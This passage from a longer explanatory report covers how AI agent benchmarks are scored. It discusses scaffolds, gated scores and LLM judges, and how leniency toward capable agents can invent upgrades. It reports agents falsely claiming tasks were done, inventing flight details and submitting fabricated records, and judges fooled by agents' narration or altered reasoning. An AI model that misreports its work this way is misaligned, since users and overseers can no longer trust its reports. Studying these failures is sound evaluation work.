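To separate the effects of the two repairs, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the duplicates task with five seeds, using both scaffolds and scoring every run both ways. With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted exactly the same file for each seed. The original scorer gave every model 0.987 and F₁ gave every model 1.000, so changing only the scorer left a seven-way tie. The models separated once they had to make the decisions themselves:

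| Model | Original scorer | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Changing only the scaffold changes the scores, but the scores measure the work poorly. Four models submitted perfect records, yet their scores under the original scorer ranged from 0.768 to 0.948. Llama scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records. GPT-4o mini scored zero only because it never submitted anything.

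Scaffolds also affect scores on other benchmarks. On 15 of τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.667 with one of the benchmark's four scaffolds and 0.400 with another. Some of that gap may be noise, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 on one of these tests and 0.867 when it was repeated with the same settings.

### Averages and worst runs

With both repairs in place, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on five tasks with ten seeds each, or 50 runs per model. Besides the mean, they report the worst run and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of tail risk from finance. It is the average of the worst share α of the runs. With n runs sorted from worst to best as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎,

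CVaR = (1 / αn) · (x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍αₙ₎)

At α = 20%, CVaR here is the average of the ten worst runs. The table gives F₁ scores, and some of the CVaR values were calculated from the published results for individual seeds.

| Model | Mean | CVaR (ten worst runs) | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.000 |
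| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GPT-4o ranks fifth with a mean score of 0.805, but the mean does not show that some of its runs failed completely. Zhang and colleagues repeated the duplicates task 30 times to find out why. GPT-4o solved it 14 times and scored zero 16 times. Every run began with a request for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request but marked the error as worth retrying, just as it did for temporary faults. In the successful runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the others, it repeated the same request until it gave up, then submitted an empty file and truthfully logged that it could not fetch the data.

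GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are harder to rank. Their means differ by only 0.006. Haiku has the better worst run and CVaR, but nearly all of that advantage comes from one run in which GPT-5 scored zero. Without that run, GPT-5's ten worst runs would average about 0.80, the same as Haiku's. GPT-5 also scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku. The better choice depends on whether a rare total failure is worse than frequent small omissions.

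The worst score is also an unreliable statistic. If a model failed completely in 2% of its runs, the chance of seeing no such failure in 50 independent runs would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Haiku's lack of complete failures therefore does not rule out the failure rate observed for GPT-5. Adding runs can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged, so comparing worst scores is fair only between models with the same number of runs. The same holds for pass^k, which depends on the number of runs, k.

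The zeros at the bottom of the table reflect failures to produce a usable submission. Llama obtained about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the paging and wrote the file, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. Qwen never managed a valid submission. These failures would matter to a user, but they are not evidence that the models made bad decisions about faults and duplicates.

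Zhang and colleagues left out another task for a related reason. The model had to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), but the output limits of 6,000 or 12,000 tokens left room for less than a third of them. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.043 on this task. Without the scaffold, a task meant to test a model's decisions can end up measuring how much text it can copy.

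### Weighted sums and gates

The original rubric would have been too lenient even if "correctness" had meant what it suggests. That criterion carries 30% of the marks, so an agent with worthless records and full marks elsewhere would score 0.70. In general, a run can fail a criterion of weight w completely and still score 1 − w. A gate prevents this by multiplying the total:

score = g · Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

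Here xᵢ is the mark on criterion i, and g is 1 if the run meets the essential condition and 0 otherwise, so the agent with worthless records now scores 0.

ComtradeBench's scorer had two gates, but they did not distinguish invented records from correct ones. One gate halves the marks for efficiency and observability if the correctness mark falls below 70% of its maximum. The empty file triggered this gate with 18 of 30 correctness points (60%), but lost only about 12 points. The invented records had full marks for "correctness", so they did not trigger it. Even if the scorer had checked the records, an agent with no correct data and full marks elsewhere would have kept 57.5 points. An effective gate must check whether the data is correct and cancel the other credit if it is not.

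*Beyond Task Completion* applies a much stricter gate to τ-bench, in a method it calls procedure-aware evaluation. A run that τ-bench counts as a success keeps that status only if an LLM judge finds that it meets six conditions:

- The agent's actions complied with the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- Its claims about its own actions matched what it did.
- It reported data from the system accurately.
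- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

If U is τ-bench's own verdict and each I is the verdict on one condition, all of them 0 or 1, the gated result is

U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆

A single violation therefore cancels the success. The gate lowered the success rates of all three models tested:

| Model | Shop, reported | Shop, gated | Airline, reported | Airline, gated |
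|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one condition, depending on the model and domain. On the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before the gate was applied but lower afterwards. Mistral's most common violation on the airline tasks was misreporting data, such as miscalculating refunds or inventing flight details. The judge also gave all three models perfect marks for tone, so including tone in a weighted score would have added points to every model without separating good agents from bad ones.

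The judge was GPT-5, which was also the agent that came out best. It had the policy, the complete transcript and the task's correct answer. Reviewers manually checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had disqualified and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases. The strictest judge in Im's experiment did far worse, rejecting most of the correct episodes once it had the policy. Access to the correct answer may have helped GPT-5. But unlike Im's annotators, the reviewers knew that the judge had flagged every case. They also checked only flagged runs, so their review does not show how many violations the judge missed.

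### What gates throw away

A gate penalizes a trivial violation as heavily as a serious one. Under the rule in *Beyond Task Completion*, an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation and one that misstates a minor rule both score zero. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests weighting violations by risk instead.

Errors in the gates also accumulate. If each of six conditions wrongly fails a good run 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 0.95⁶ or about 74% of good runs pass all six. Some of the false alarms in the manual review came from differences in wording, such as "forfeited" versus "non-refundable".

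A badly chosen gate can give good work a score of zero for reasons unrelated to its quality. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, studied the gates in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks scored mostly by scripts. They sorted the gates into critical gates that protect the result itself, process gates that enforce a method, and administrative gates that concern packaging. An agent might compute every value correctly but score zero because it saved them in "result.csv" and the script looks for "results.csv".

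Sediqin and colleagues looked for failed runs in which only the packaging was wrong, the instructions had not specified the format, and the values matched the reference answer. They found none among eight agent configurations on 97 tasks each. In the main experiment, which had five configurations, every candidate also had wrong values. So there is no evidence on this benchmark that administrative gates failed any run that deserved to pass.

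The loss of partial progress is easier to show, because Sediqin and colleagues apply a strict test of their own. They trust a recorded pass only if the scoring script reproduces it, the agent computed its answers or read them from a legitimate source, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and five repeat runs fall in the same score band. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did.

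A partly correct run can never meet the first condition, so the gate treats it like a total failure. Partial scores made up between 26% and 38% of each agent's results on Agents' Last Exam in the main experiment. Missing evidence also counts against the agent. Ten of the 84 recorded passes failed the gate automatically because their scoring scripts do not run offline. Without those ten, the share that passes the gate rises to 25.7%. Sediqin and colleagues keep the original score and report the four checks separately, so a reader can see which condition a run failed.

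Another option is to apply gates to small parts of a task. In *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), research agents fill in an eight-by-eight table, for example with figures for eight car manufacturers. An LLM grader marks each of the 64 cells 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 against a reference answer. For some cells the correct answer is "not available", because no authoritative source discloses the figure. Any precise number in such a cell scores 0, however convincing its derivation looks, but the agent keeps its marks for the other cells.

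This scheme gives credit for partial progress, but it can also reward answers that make very little. A cell earns 0.25 for a "marginally relevant attempt", so an agent that made only such attempts would score 25%. The nine models that Xie and colleagues tested scored between 16.8% and 33.4%, and a score in that range could reflect a few good answers or many weak ones. A sensible compromise is to use gates only for conditions the work is useless without, such as the records being real, and to give graded credit for the rest.

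### Submitting nothing and submitting nonsense

It took only a few prepared files to show that ComtradeBench's scorer never checked the data. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a standard test with five kinds of submission: correct, empty, invented, padded with duplicates, and correct with a contradictory report. The correct submission must score strictly higher than every submission with worse data. The test runs in seconds without calling a language model. Adapting it to three benchmarks took 111 to 196 lines of code each.

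Other benchmarks' scorers did better than ComtradeBench's. τ-bench's scorer gave a successful recorded run full marks, then gave it zero when Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database write or changed a required answer. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether models write tool calls correctly, accepted the correct call in all 400 test entries and rejected every faulty version. The scorer for GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, accepted five correct answers in various formats and rejected five invented ones.

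Zhang and colleagues also examined the scoring code of nine benchmarks, including these four. ComtradeBench was the only one whose scorer checked only form and self-reported information. ToolBench, which relies mainly on an LLM judge and has no correct answers on file, could also credit a made-up answer in the right format. Testing this is more expensive because every test submission requires a call to the judge. The nine benchmarks suggest that most rule-based scorers check the result, though they are all well known and not a representative sample.

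A scorer can reject every fabrication and still reward an agent for doing nothing. On τ-bench, 5 of the 115 shop tasks pass with an empty trajectory, because they require neither a database change nor an answer. In the airline domain, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent gets credit on 38% of tasks. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist lets developers check by hand whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test and whether a passing score means success.

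Like the two-fact write check, the airline scorer can pass an agent that does nothing when the policy forbids what the customer wants, even though the customer never gets a reply. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the others would show how much an agent adds. Mistral Large 3's reported 40% on the airline tasks is only two points above the do-nothing score, but the two figures may come from different versions of the tasks, which the maintainers have revised over time.

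## Web, desktop and phone agents whose own account sways the judge

ComtradeBench's original scorer relied on the agent's own log and record count. Judges of web, desktop and phone agents often rely on the agent's account too. In one task from WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work on a business platform, the agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. Lù and colleagues report that a judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the run.

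### What the judge receives

Each step of an agent's run produces a screenshot, an action and usually a few sentences describing what the agent sees and what it will do next. The action might be a click at a pair of coordinates or a typed string. Some benchmarks also record the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, links and fields on the page. The agent's explanations and closing message make up its narration.

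The agent's narration is the easiest part for the judge to read because it is already in words and relates each step to the task. A click at certain coordinates means little until the judge finds that point on the screenshot, and the detail that decides the verdict may be one small checkbox. Screenshots are also bulky. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) needed about 500 megabytes to send hundreds of them in a single request, which worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Benchmarks commonly give the judge all the text but only the last few screenshots.

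Even a complete set of screenshots can lack information the judge needs. *ProRe* (2025) describes a phone agent that gave a wrong answer because its screen showed only some of the event names it needed. A judge that sees the same screens can't find the missing names either.

### Failures that read like successes

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,019 runs by agents from four model families on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators independently labelled each run after reviewing every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs they labelled. Senior reviewers discussed the other 282 in pairs, and the team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed or remembered it instead of finding it in the environment. The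 judges' prompt included the same rule.

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges, giving each the task, the text of every step and the last five screenshots. The prompt included a warning that the history might contain false claims of success. The table shows six of the judges. Its last column applies the error rates from the full set to a hypothetical agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time.

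| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Hard failures rejected | Measured score (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.7% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 77.3% | 34% |

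The hard failures come from a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on this subset, with 69.7% of its verdicts correct. But 70% of the runs were failures, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have done as well. Sun and colleagues chose these runs for their difficulty, so the results don't show how judges perform on ordinary runs.

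They also sorted the judges' errors by type. In two-thirds of the errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a shopping agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the task required the command "git status", but the command never appeared in the terminal. They call such runs false successes, the term Advani uses for customer-service agents.

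Sun and colleagues state that this was the most common error for every judge and accounted for at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. Their own figures contradict this for GPT-5.2. Its recall rates imply that it accepted about 45 failures and rejected about 119 successes, so false passes of every kind made up only about 27% of its errors. The 48% may be the minimum among the seven judges shown in the published breakdown. Across all the judges, false passes still outnumbered false fails by three to one.

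### Text against screenshots

To find out what the verdicts depended on, Sun and colleagues reran twelve judges with one part of the input changed at a time:

| Change to the input | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No reasoning, but actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning and no actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

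For comparison, rerunning the same judge on the same input with some randomness switched on changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots therefore had no more effect than chance, while removing the text had a much larger one. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account more than on the screen, and that this explains their leniency.

The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Much of the effect came from the list of actions, which records what the agent did, not what it claimed. Judges became less accurate when the text was removed, so on balance it helped them. The drop was several times the average on websites, where typed text shows what the agent was trying to do. If the narration caused the false passes, removing it should have reduced them, but average accuracy can't show whether it did.

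Every judge in these tests had at least one screenshot, but Lù and colleagues also hid the page from a judge based on GPT-4o mini. When it saw only the agent's text, 60.7% of the runs it passed were real successes. Adding the final screenshot raised this by less than four points, to 64.5%, and adding the accessibility tree as well lowered it to 62.1%.

In one of their examples, an agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed without looking at the page. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that altering an agent's reasoning text can raise the number of false passes.

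### Why precision is hard to compare

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks and tested 12 judges, mainly on precision, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. The best judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, reached 69.8%.

This does not mean that the judge accepted 30% of the failures. With p, m and f as in the earlier formula for the measured score,

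precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

GPT-4o accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. If about 30% of all runs succeeded, as the expert labels for individual agents suggest, it accepted only about 15% of the failed ones. Its precision was low largely because most runs failed.

Judges of phone agents appear to do much better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combined six judging methods with five models and tested the resulting 30 judges on 931 runs. The most accurate one, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt, accepted 96.3% of the successes and about 15% of the failures. Its precision was 87.6%, but 53% of these runs were successes. At those rates, its precision would fall to about 73% on a set with only 30% successes.

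Precision was also a poor guide to how well a judge ranks agents. Wang and colleagues compared the success rates from each judge with those from human labels for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. Judges' precision had a correlation of 0.00 with how well they ranked the combinations, while their F₁ score had a correlation of 0.90. The judge with the highest precision, 92.3%, accepted only 63.8% of the successes, and its success rates were off by 15.9 points on average. The judge with the lowest precision, 73.3%, accepted nearly every success and was off by 17.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the best judge.

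The underlying model often determined the direction of the error. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges rejected, most often because they relied on the final screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted. In many of these, the agent had ignored a condition, such as a requirement that the parking lot be the nearest one.

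Newer judges are more accurate in some tests but only stricter in others. On OSReward, GPT-4o accepted 31% of the failures, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, accepted 11% to 12% and still recognised more than 90% of the successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reassessed 292 of Lù and colleagues' runs, this time without screenshots. Its general-purpose judges had a precision of 77% to 89% but accepted only 35% to 65% of the successes. These ranges imply that each judge would have reported a success rate between 13% and 27%, when the true rate was 32%. Kev-4B, a small model specialised in such decisions, would have reported 43%.

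Some of the apparent strictness may come from the labels. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had counted as successes and found that 8 were failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one whose picture came from a phone. A judge that correctly rejected this run would have been scored as wrong. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of these successes that were really failures is wide, roughly 12% to 46%.

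### Valid runs that the rules reject

If judges pass too many failures, an obvious alternative is to go back to scoring by fixed rules. Lù and colleagues compared both with the experts. These are the success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
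| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's score, while the rules understated them all. For Claude and GPT-4o, the rules were off by more than the judge. Both also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher.

Across all five benchmarks, 83.8% of the runs that the rules accepted were real successes, a higher precision than any judge achieved. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of the successes. One WebArena task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

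Rules for desktop tasks have the same weakness. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked by hand how the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark, had scored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scripts had passed no failed runs, but one annotator found 37 valid runs that they had rejected and another found 35, with 34 in common. The main reasons were that some tasks had several correct solutions and some instructions were ambiguous.

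This matters for studies that use such scripts to assess judges. Sun and colleagues also compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripts, and in 88% of the disagreements the judge passed a run that the script failed. They attribute the disagreements to the judges' leniency but acknowledge that the scripts are imperfect. Some of the disputed runs were probably valid, so the study's results from human labels are preferable.

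### Changing what the judge relies on

The simplest remedy is to withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge. Wang and colleagues' method does this, giving the judge the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run. It reached about 91% accuracy with both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. When they limited the judge to three screenshots, adding the reasoning improved GPT-5 mini by 1.7 points and Qwen not at all. Withholding it therefore makes judges only slightly worse, which agrees with the 1.8-point difference in Sun and colleagues' test.

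The phone runs were short, however, and 48 screenshots covered every step in 98.7% of them, whereas desktop runs can last 100 steps. More screenshots don't always help. GPT-5 mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones. The accuracy figures also don't show whether withholding the reasoning reduces false passes, though researchers have tested something similar on coding agents by randomly showing or hiding the final message.

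Another remedy is to have the judge describe what a successful run should look like before it evaluates the actual run and the agent's account of it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that this improved the detection of failures by 25 percentage points and accuracy by 14. Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, an explicit instruction to verify that the task is complete, but they did not test it.

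A judge can also look for evidence itself. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests a system that inspects the application and then writes checks for the task. It accepted 7.7% of failures on phone tasks and 13.9% on OSWorld's desktop tasks, compared with 15.4% and 27.9% for a judge that only read the record. Model-generated checks written without this inspection hardly helped, accepting 16.9% of failures on phone tasks and 25.9% on desktop tasks.

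*VeriCUA* reached no decision on about a fifth of these runs, and counting those as failures lowers the share of successes it recognises. On OSWorld it accepted 71.3% of the successes, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary judge. An agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time would score 47% with the ordinary judge, 7 points too high, and 37% with *VeriCUA*, 3 points too low. *VeriCUA* also needs access to the application in the state the agent left it, so it cannot judge old recordings.

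A judge can use tools to search through the files of a recorded run. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested this on recordings of people doing long computer tasks, and created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a similar task. Tools helped some models but made open-weight models worse. Judges also differed drastically in how well they accepted valid runs and rejected failed ones, even though there was no agent's narration to mislead them. Removing the narration would therefore not make all judges reliable.

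Lù and colleagues' figures show the limits of combining rules with a judge, although the researchers did not test a combination. If a run had to satisfy both, the benchmark would accept at most 55.9% of the successes, because the rules reject the rest. If satisfying either were enough, it would accept at least as many failures as the judge does alone. Even where the rules never pass a failure, as in the OSWorld-Verified audit, a judge that reviews their rejections receives every failure. It would recover valid runs that the rules rejected, but it would still wrongly pass failures. Having people review the rejections avoids that problem but requires their time.

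Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to judge runs, using about 97,000 judgments on which several strong judges had agreed. They then trained it further on about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes that it had missed. The share of failures it rejected rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, and on the hard subset from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. For an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time, the measured score would drop from 64% to 43%.

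## Coding agents judged without running the tests

Developers often have a language model assess a coding agent's patch, the set of changes it proposes to a program, without running the project's tests. One reason is that running the tests can require a separate installation of the software for every task, as *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) explains. Judging the text alone avoids this setup, but it can be less reliable and more sensitive to style. Many scaffolds also use a language model internally to pick which of several generated patches to submit, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

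Developers mostly want to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li tested whether a judge's leniency applies equally to both versions and so cancels out in the comparison, and found that it does not.

### Thirty-five agents and three judges

Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all built on a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent but with different models, settings and scaffold releases. For each agent, Li took the patches for 250 of the benchmark's 500 issues (bug reports), along with the recorded test results. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Twelve were model upgrades, and the rest changed the scaffold, the settings or the model variant.

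Three judges decided whether each patch resolved its issue. They saw the project name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the agent's reasoning. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable after 87% of the patches, so the main results exclude it. The table gives each judge's error rates for the median agent. The last column applies those rates to a hypothetical agent that truly resolves 60% of issues.

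| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Range across agents | Working patches rejected | Measured score (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 63% |

GPT-6 Sol's score is close to the truth only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel each other out at this success rate. For an agent that resolves 20% of issues, the same error rates would give a score of 48%.

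The judges may be lenient because the code looks well written. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that judges give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. Its tests covered a single model family, so this bias is only a possible explanation for Li's results.

### Better agents' failures pass more often

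The ranges in the table are wide partly because different agents fail on different issues, and some bad patches are easier to spot than others. To remove that effect, Li compared failed patches from different agents for the same issue. The judges accepted failures from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the other half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate on the tests and the judges' leniency toward its failures averaged 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The judges also accepted more of the more capable agents' working patches, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling those agents' successes from their failures.

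Li later repeated the test on eight configurations of another scaffold, OpenHands. The correlation was 0.94, and the gap between the better and worse halves was 18 to 28 points. This shows that the pattern is not specific to one scaffold, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for other tasks. The four web agents that Lù and colleagues studied show a similar pattern, but four are too few to establish it.

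The judges' acceptance rate for failures was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that every other agent had solved than on issues that none had. This suggests that the explanation is not that capable agents come closer to a correct solution when they fail. If it were, the judges would probably have accepted more failures on issues that most other agents had solved.

Faulty tests are another possible explanation. If the tests reject some good patches, and capable agents write more of those, the judges would be right to accept them. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and gave it the maintainers' fix and tests. It rated 41 of the patches (23%) correct. In 18 of those cases, it reported that the tests might require details that were not in the issue. But the share rated correct was no higher for capable agents, so faulty tests could account for some of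 the apparent false passes without explaining the trend. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human has yet reviewed the patches. Li has also not published the code or the individual verdicts, so other researchers cannot fully check the results.

### How a fixed judge can invent an improvement

Agent-dependent error matters because it does not cancel when a developer compares two versions. Let a be the share of successful runs that the judge accepts (1 − m in the earlier formula) and f the share of failed runs that it accepts. An agent that truly succeeds at rate p then has the judged rate

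q = pa + (1 − p)f = f + Yp, where Y = a − f

Y is Youden's index, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts failures at the same rate as successes.

Now let o stand for the old version and n for the new one. The judged difference is

qₙ − qₒ = fₙ + Yₙpₙ − fₒ − Yₒpₒ

Since Yₙ = Yₒ + (aₙ − aₒ) − (fₙ − fₒ), this becomes

qₙ − qₒ = Yₒ(pₙ − pₒ) + δ

δ = pₙ(aₙ − aₒ) + (1 − pₙ)(fₙ − fₒ)

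The first term is the real improvement multiplied by Yₒ, which shrinks it. The second term, δ, comes from the change in the judge's error rates. If the error rates stay the same, δ is zero and the judge understates the improvement but gets its direction right. Subtracting the real improvement gives the error in the comparison:

error = δ − (1 − Yₒ)(pₙ − pₒ)

Suppose the old and new versions of a coding agent both succeed on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 80% of each version's successes. It accepts 30% of the old version's failures but 36% of the new version's, because those look more plausible. The old version's judged rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 55%, and the new version's is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 58%. The developer sees a three-point improvement even though the true success rate hasn't changed.

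The judge did not change in this example. Some teams monitor a judge by periodically having it rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs. That check would find nothing wrong, because the set contains no outputs from the new version.

The two terms can also offset each other. If the new version truly succeeds on 60% of tasks, its judged rate is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 62.4%. The real gain of 10 points shrinks to 5, and δ adds 2.4, so the developer sees a gain of 7.4 points, which understates the improvement even though the judge has become more lenient.

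### Upgrades that the tests could not confirm

In nine of the 20 version pairs, the tests showed a clear improvement, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. The tests were inconclusive for the other 11. Li had three judges compare each pair, for a total of 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge declared an improvement that the tests could not establish, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests had found. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests had shown to be worse.

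The eight comparisons cover fewer than eight upgrades, because several judges assessed the same pair. All three judges put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4 by 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points with an interval from −1.2 to 8.9. Two judges gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, run with high reasoning effort and a newer scaffold, gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points, but it did 0.4 points worse on the tests. In the other six comparisons, the new version did at least slightly better on the tests, so the upgrade may have been real, but the judge's scores made it look more certain than the evidence allowed.

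The eight unsupported upgrades are also weaker evidence of agent-dependent error than they may seem. Li simulated judges whose error rates depended on the issue but not on the agent. Those judges disagreed with the tests' conclusion in about 33% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the real judges, because shrinkage alone makes a judge miss many real improvements. The direct effect of agent-dependent error on the judged differences is better evidence. Li detected this effect in 32 of the 60 comparisons, compared with about 1% for the simulated judges. On average, it added 6.8 points to the new version's lead. Shrinkage removed about 4 points, so the judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on balance.

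The judges nevertheless ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79. The agents' true success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, so an error of a few points hardly affects the ranking. But half of the version pairs differed by less than five points, so an error of the same size can determine which version looks better.

### Correcting with the old version's error rates

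If a developer knows the judge's error rates, the formula for q can be solved for the true success rate:

p = (q − f) / Y

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for LLM judges. The correction requires measuring a and f on outputs with known results. A team often has such outputs only for the old version, and may be tempted to reuse those error rates for the new one.

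In the example where both versions succeed on 50% of tasks, the corrected rate for the new version is (0.58 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 56%. The true rate is 50%, so the correction doubles the error in the measured gain from 3 points to 6. In general, the correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies δ, leaving an error of δ / Yₒ. If the new version truly succeeds on 60% of tasks, its corrected rate is 64.8%, and a 2.6-point understatement of the gain becomes a 4.8-point overstatement.

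On SWE-bench Verified, correcting with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges' median Youden indices were only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by them multiplied δ by 2.6 to 5.3. More than a third of the corrected rates were below 0% or above 100%, and Li had to set them to 0% or 100%.

Some of this added error is unrelated to the agent. The division also magnifies random error in the measured error rates, and the correction increased the average error by a factor of 1.7 even for the simulated judges, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase varies with the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did assess, the correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

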